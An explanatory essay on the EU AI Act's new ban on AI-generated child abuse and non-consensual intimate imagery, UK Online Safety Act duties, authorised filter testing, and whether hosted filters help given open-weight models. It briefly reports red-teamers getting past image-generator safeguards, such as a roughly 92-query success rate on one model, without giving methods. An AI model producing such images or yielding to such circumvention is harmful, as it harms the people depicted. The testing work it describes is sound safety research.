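From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent. Neither ban was in the European Commission's original proposal. The Council, which represents national governments, and the Parliament added them in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament adopted the whole amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026).

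The law treats the company that provides a system differently from whoever uses it. Under the official text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. A general image generator has no such purpose, so it breaks the ban only if both of these are true:

- producing the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification, and
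- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or learns of from reports.

This is a duty to have good safeguards, and a single successful attack doesn't by itself prove a breach. The explanatory recitals soften the phrase "reliably prevent". Under recital 12, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The recital lists possible measures, including cleaning training data, filtering prompts and pictures, and detecting abuse. Recitals aren't binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

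The BBC report notes that in 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, found ways past the safeguards of every AI system it tested. A rule requiring perfect safeguards would therefore have banned nearly every system. In April 2026 AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that monitors automated decision-making, argued that providers who take appropriate precautions shouldn't be liable when a third party gets past them. The final text largely follows this approach, but the precautions a provider had at launch aren't enough if it later observes or receives a report of a method that gets past them. It then has to respond.

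It is less clear how far that response must go. A company that blocks one reported wording has corrected the reported case in a narrow sense. Under Recital 12, safeguards should also take account of reasonably foreseeable circumvention, and after the cases above a company could hardly call a reworded prompt unforeseeable. The law sets no deadline for repairs and no maximum success rate for attacks. White Circle's approaches needed about 92 queries per confirmed success on GPT-Image-2, and lawyers could argue over whether such an outcome is "reproducible". The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, may help settle these questions.

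The ban also doesn't cover every kind of picture that led to it. It covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not partly nude pictures that hide the intimate parts, so it excludes many of Grok's bikini edits. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, a summary of a Politico report, counts a bikini picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister among those that led to the ban. Nor does the ban cover Mindgard's gory pictures of invented people, since they showed nobody identifiable.

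The AI Act's ban applies to users, whom it calls "deployers", only if they use a system for the purpose of making prohibited material, and bypassing a provider's safeguards does not excuse them. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a private individual who attacks an image service may instead be liable under national criminal law.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, which supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model. These should include ChatGPT and Grok. Enforcement against smaller services falls to the national authorities. When the ban began to apply, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed theirs,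 and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. UA.News reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day.

### UK duties and authorised testing

British law addresses the problem by regulating the platforms that show the pictures. The Online Safety Act requires them to take "appropriate steps" against illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent, and to remove it quickly once they know of it. Ofcom judges a company's precautions, not individual posts (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases it can ask a court to cut off a site's payments or block access to it.

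This standard also stops short of perfection. It fits X well, because Grok posted pictures where other people could see them, but less well when a generator shows a picture only to the person who requested it. Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

In the UK, a company can't legally test whether its generator will produce child sexual abuse material by trying to generate it, because making such an image is a crime even when the purpose is to improve a filter. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run these tests under strict conditions. Without such permission, a developer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how the system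 handles related but lawful requests. This is a poor substitute for direct tests, because filters' detection rates vary widely from one subject to another.

### If anyone can run an unfiltered model

These measures may seem futile when open-weight models are available, because users of those models have no account to suspend and leave no record with a provider. One argument is that if blocked users can switch to such a model, filters on hosted services inconvenience honest customers without protecting anyone.

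Much of this is true of the most serious offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, reported in October 2023 that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The foundation warned that offenders could legally download all the software they needed and then work offline, with no opportunity for detection. It found more than 3,400 AI-generated videos of abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Better filters on hosted services would do little about material that people make offline.

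These figures cover only the material analysts found and assessed, so they don't measure how much exists. Evidence from a forum of committed offenders also doesn't show what other people would do if a hosted service refused their requests.

The value of a hosted filter depends on how many blocked users go elsewhere. Let b be the share of attempted misuse that the filter blocks, and d the share of blocked users who then make the same picture with another tool. The filter reduces the total misuse by

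b · (1 − d)

With b at 90%, the reduction is 72% if one in five blocked users switches, but only 9% if nine in ten do. The objection assumes that d is close to 1, meaning nearly all blocked users switch. That may be true of the people on the forum, but d is probably much lower for casual users, because running a model privately takes some skill, suitable hardware and the intention to do it.

The Grok flood is the best evidence about casual users. Open-weight image generators had been available for more than three years, and undressing tools also existed, yet requests surged when a familiar service offered the same thing in reply to a public post. Many of these users had presumably not made such pictures before. When X restricted the public account, the flood there subsided. Nobody has measured how many users moved to Grok's private chat or another tool, so d is still unknown even in this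 case.

The Designer case supports the same conclusion. Stable Diffusion had been free to download for 17 months when 404 Media found organised and motivated people on Telegram using Microsoft's tool. They still preferred a hosted service, perhaps for its convenience or the quality of DALL·E 3's pictures.

Hosted services can also spread the pictures they generate, which a private program can't. Grok's replies appeared immediately on a social network with a vast audience, often beneath the victim's own photograph. Someone who makes a picture at home still has to publish it, and a platform can check it then. The Swift pictures went through this stage and still got 45 million views, so that check is no more reliable than the others.

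The objection is stronger if the alternative is another website. Someone whom ChatGPT refuses can use an undressing site without installing anything, and nine of the ten leading sites were still accessible to European users on the first day of the ban. But these sites are hosted services that depend on search engines, app stores, advertisers and payment companies, all of which regulators can pressure. On 2 December the Commission sent questions about undressing apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. If enforcement makes such sites harder to find and pay for, more of the people whom a filter blocks will give up, and the filter will be more useful.

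Open-weight models are harder to regulate in this way because a developer can add model-side safeguards before release but can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Recital 12 therefore asks only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the model. This gives open-source developers who take reasonable precautions some of the protection that AlgorithmWatch had urged lawmakers to provide. Under the recital, a weakness reported after release may also remain in every existing copy.
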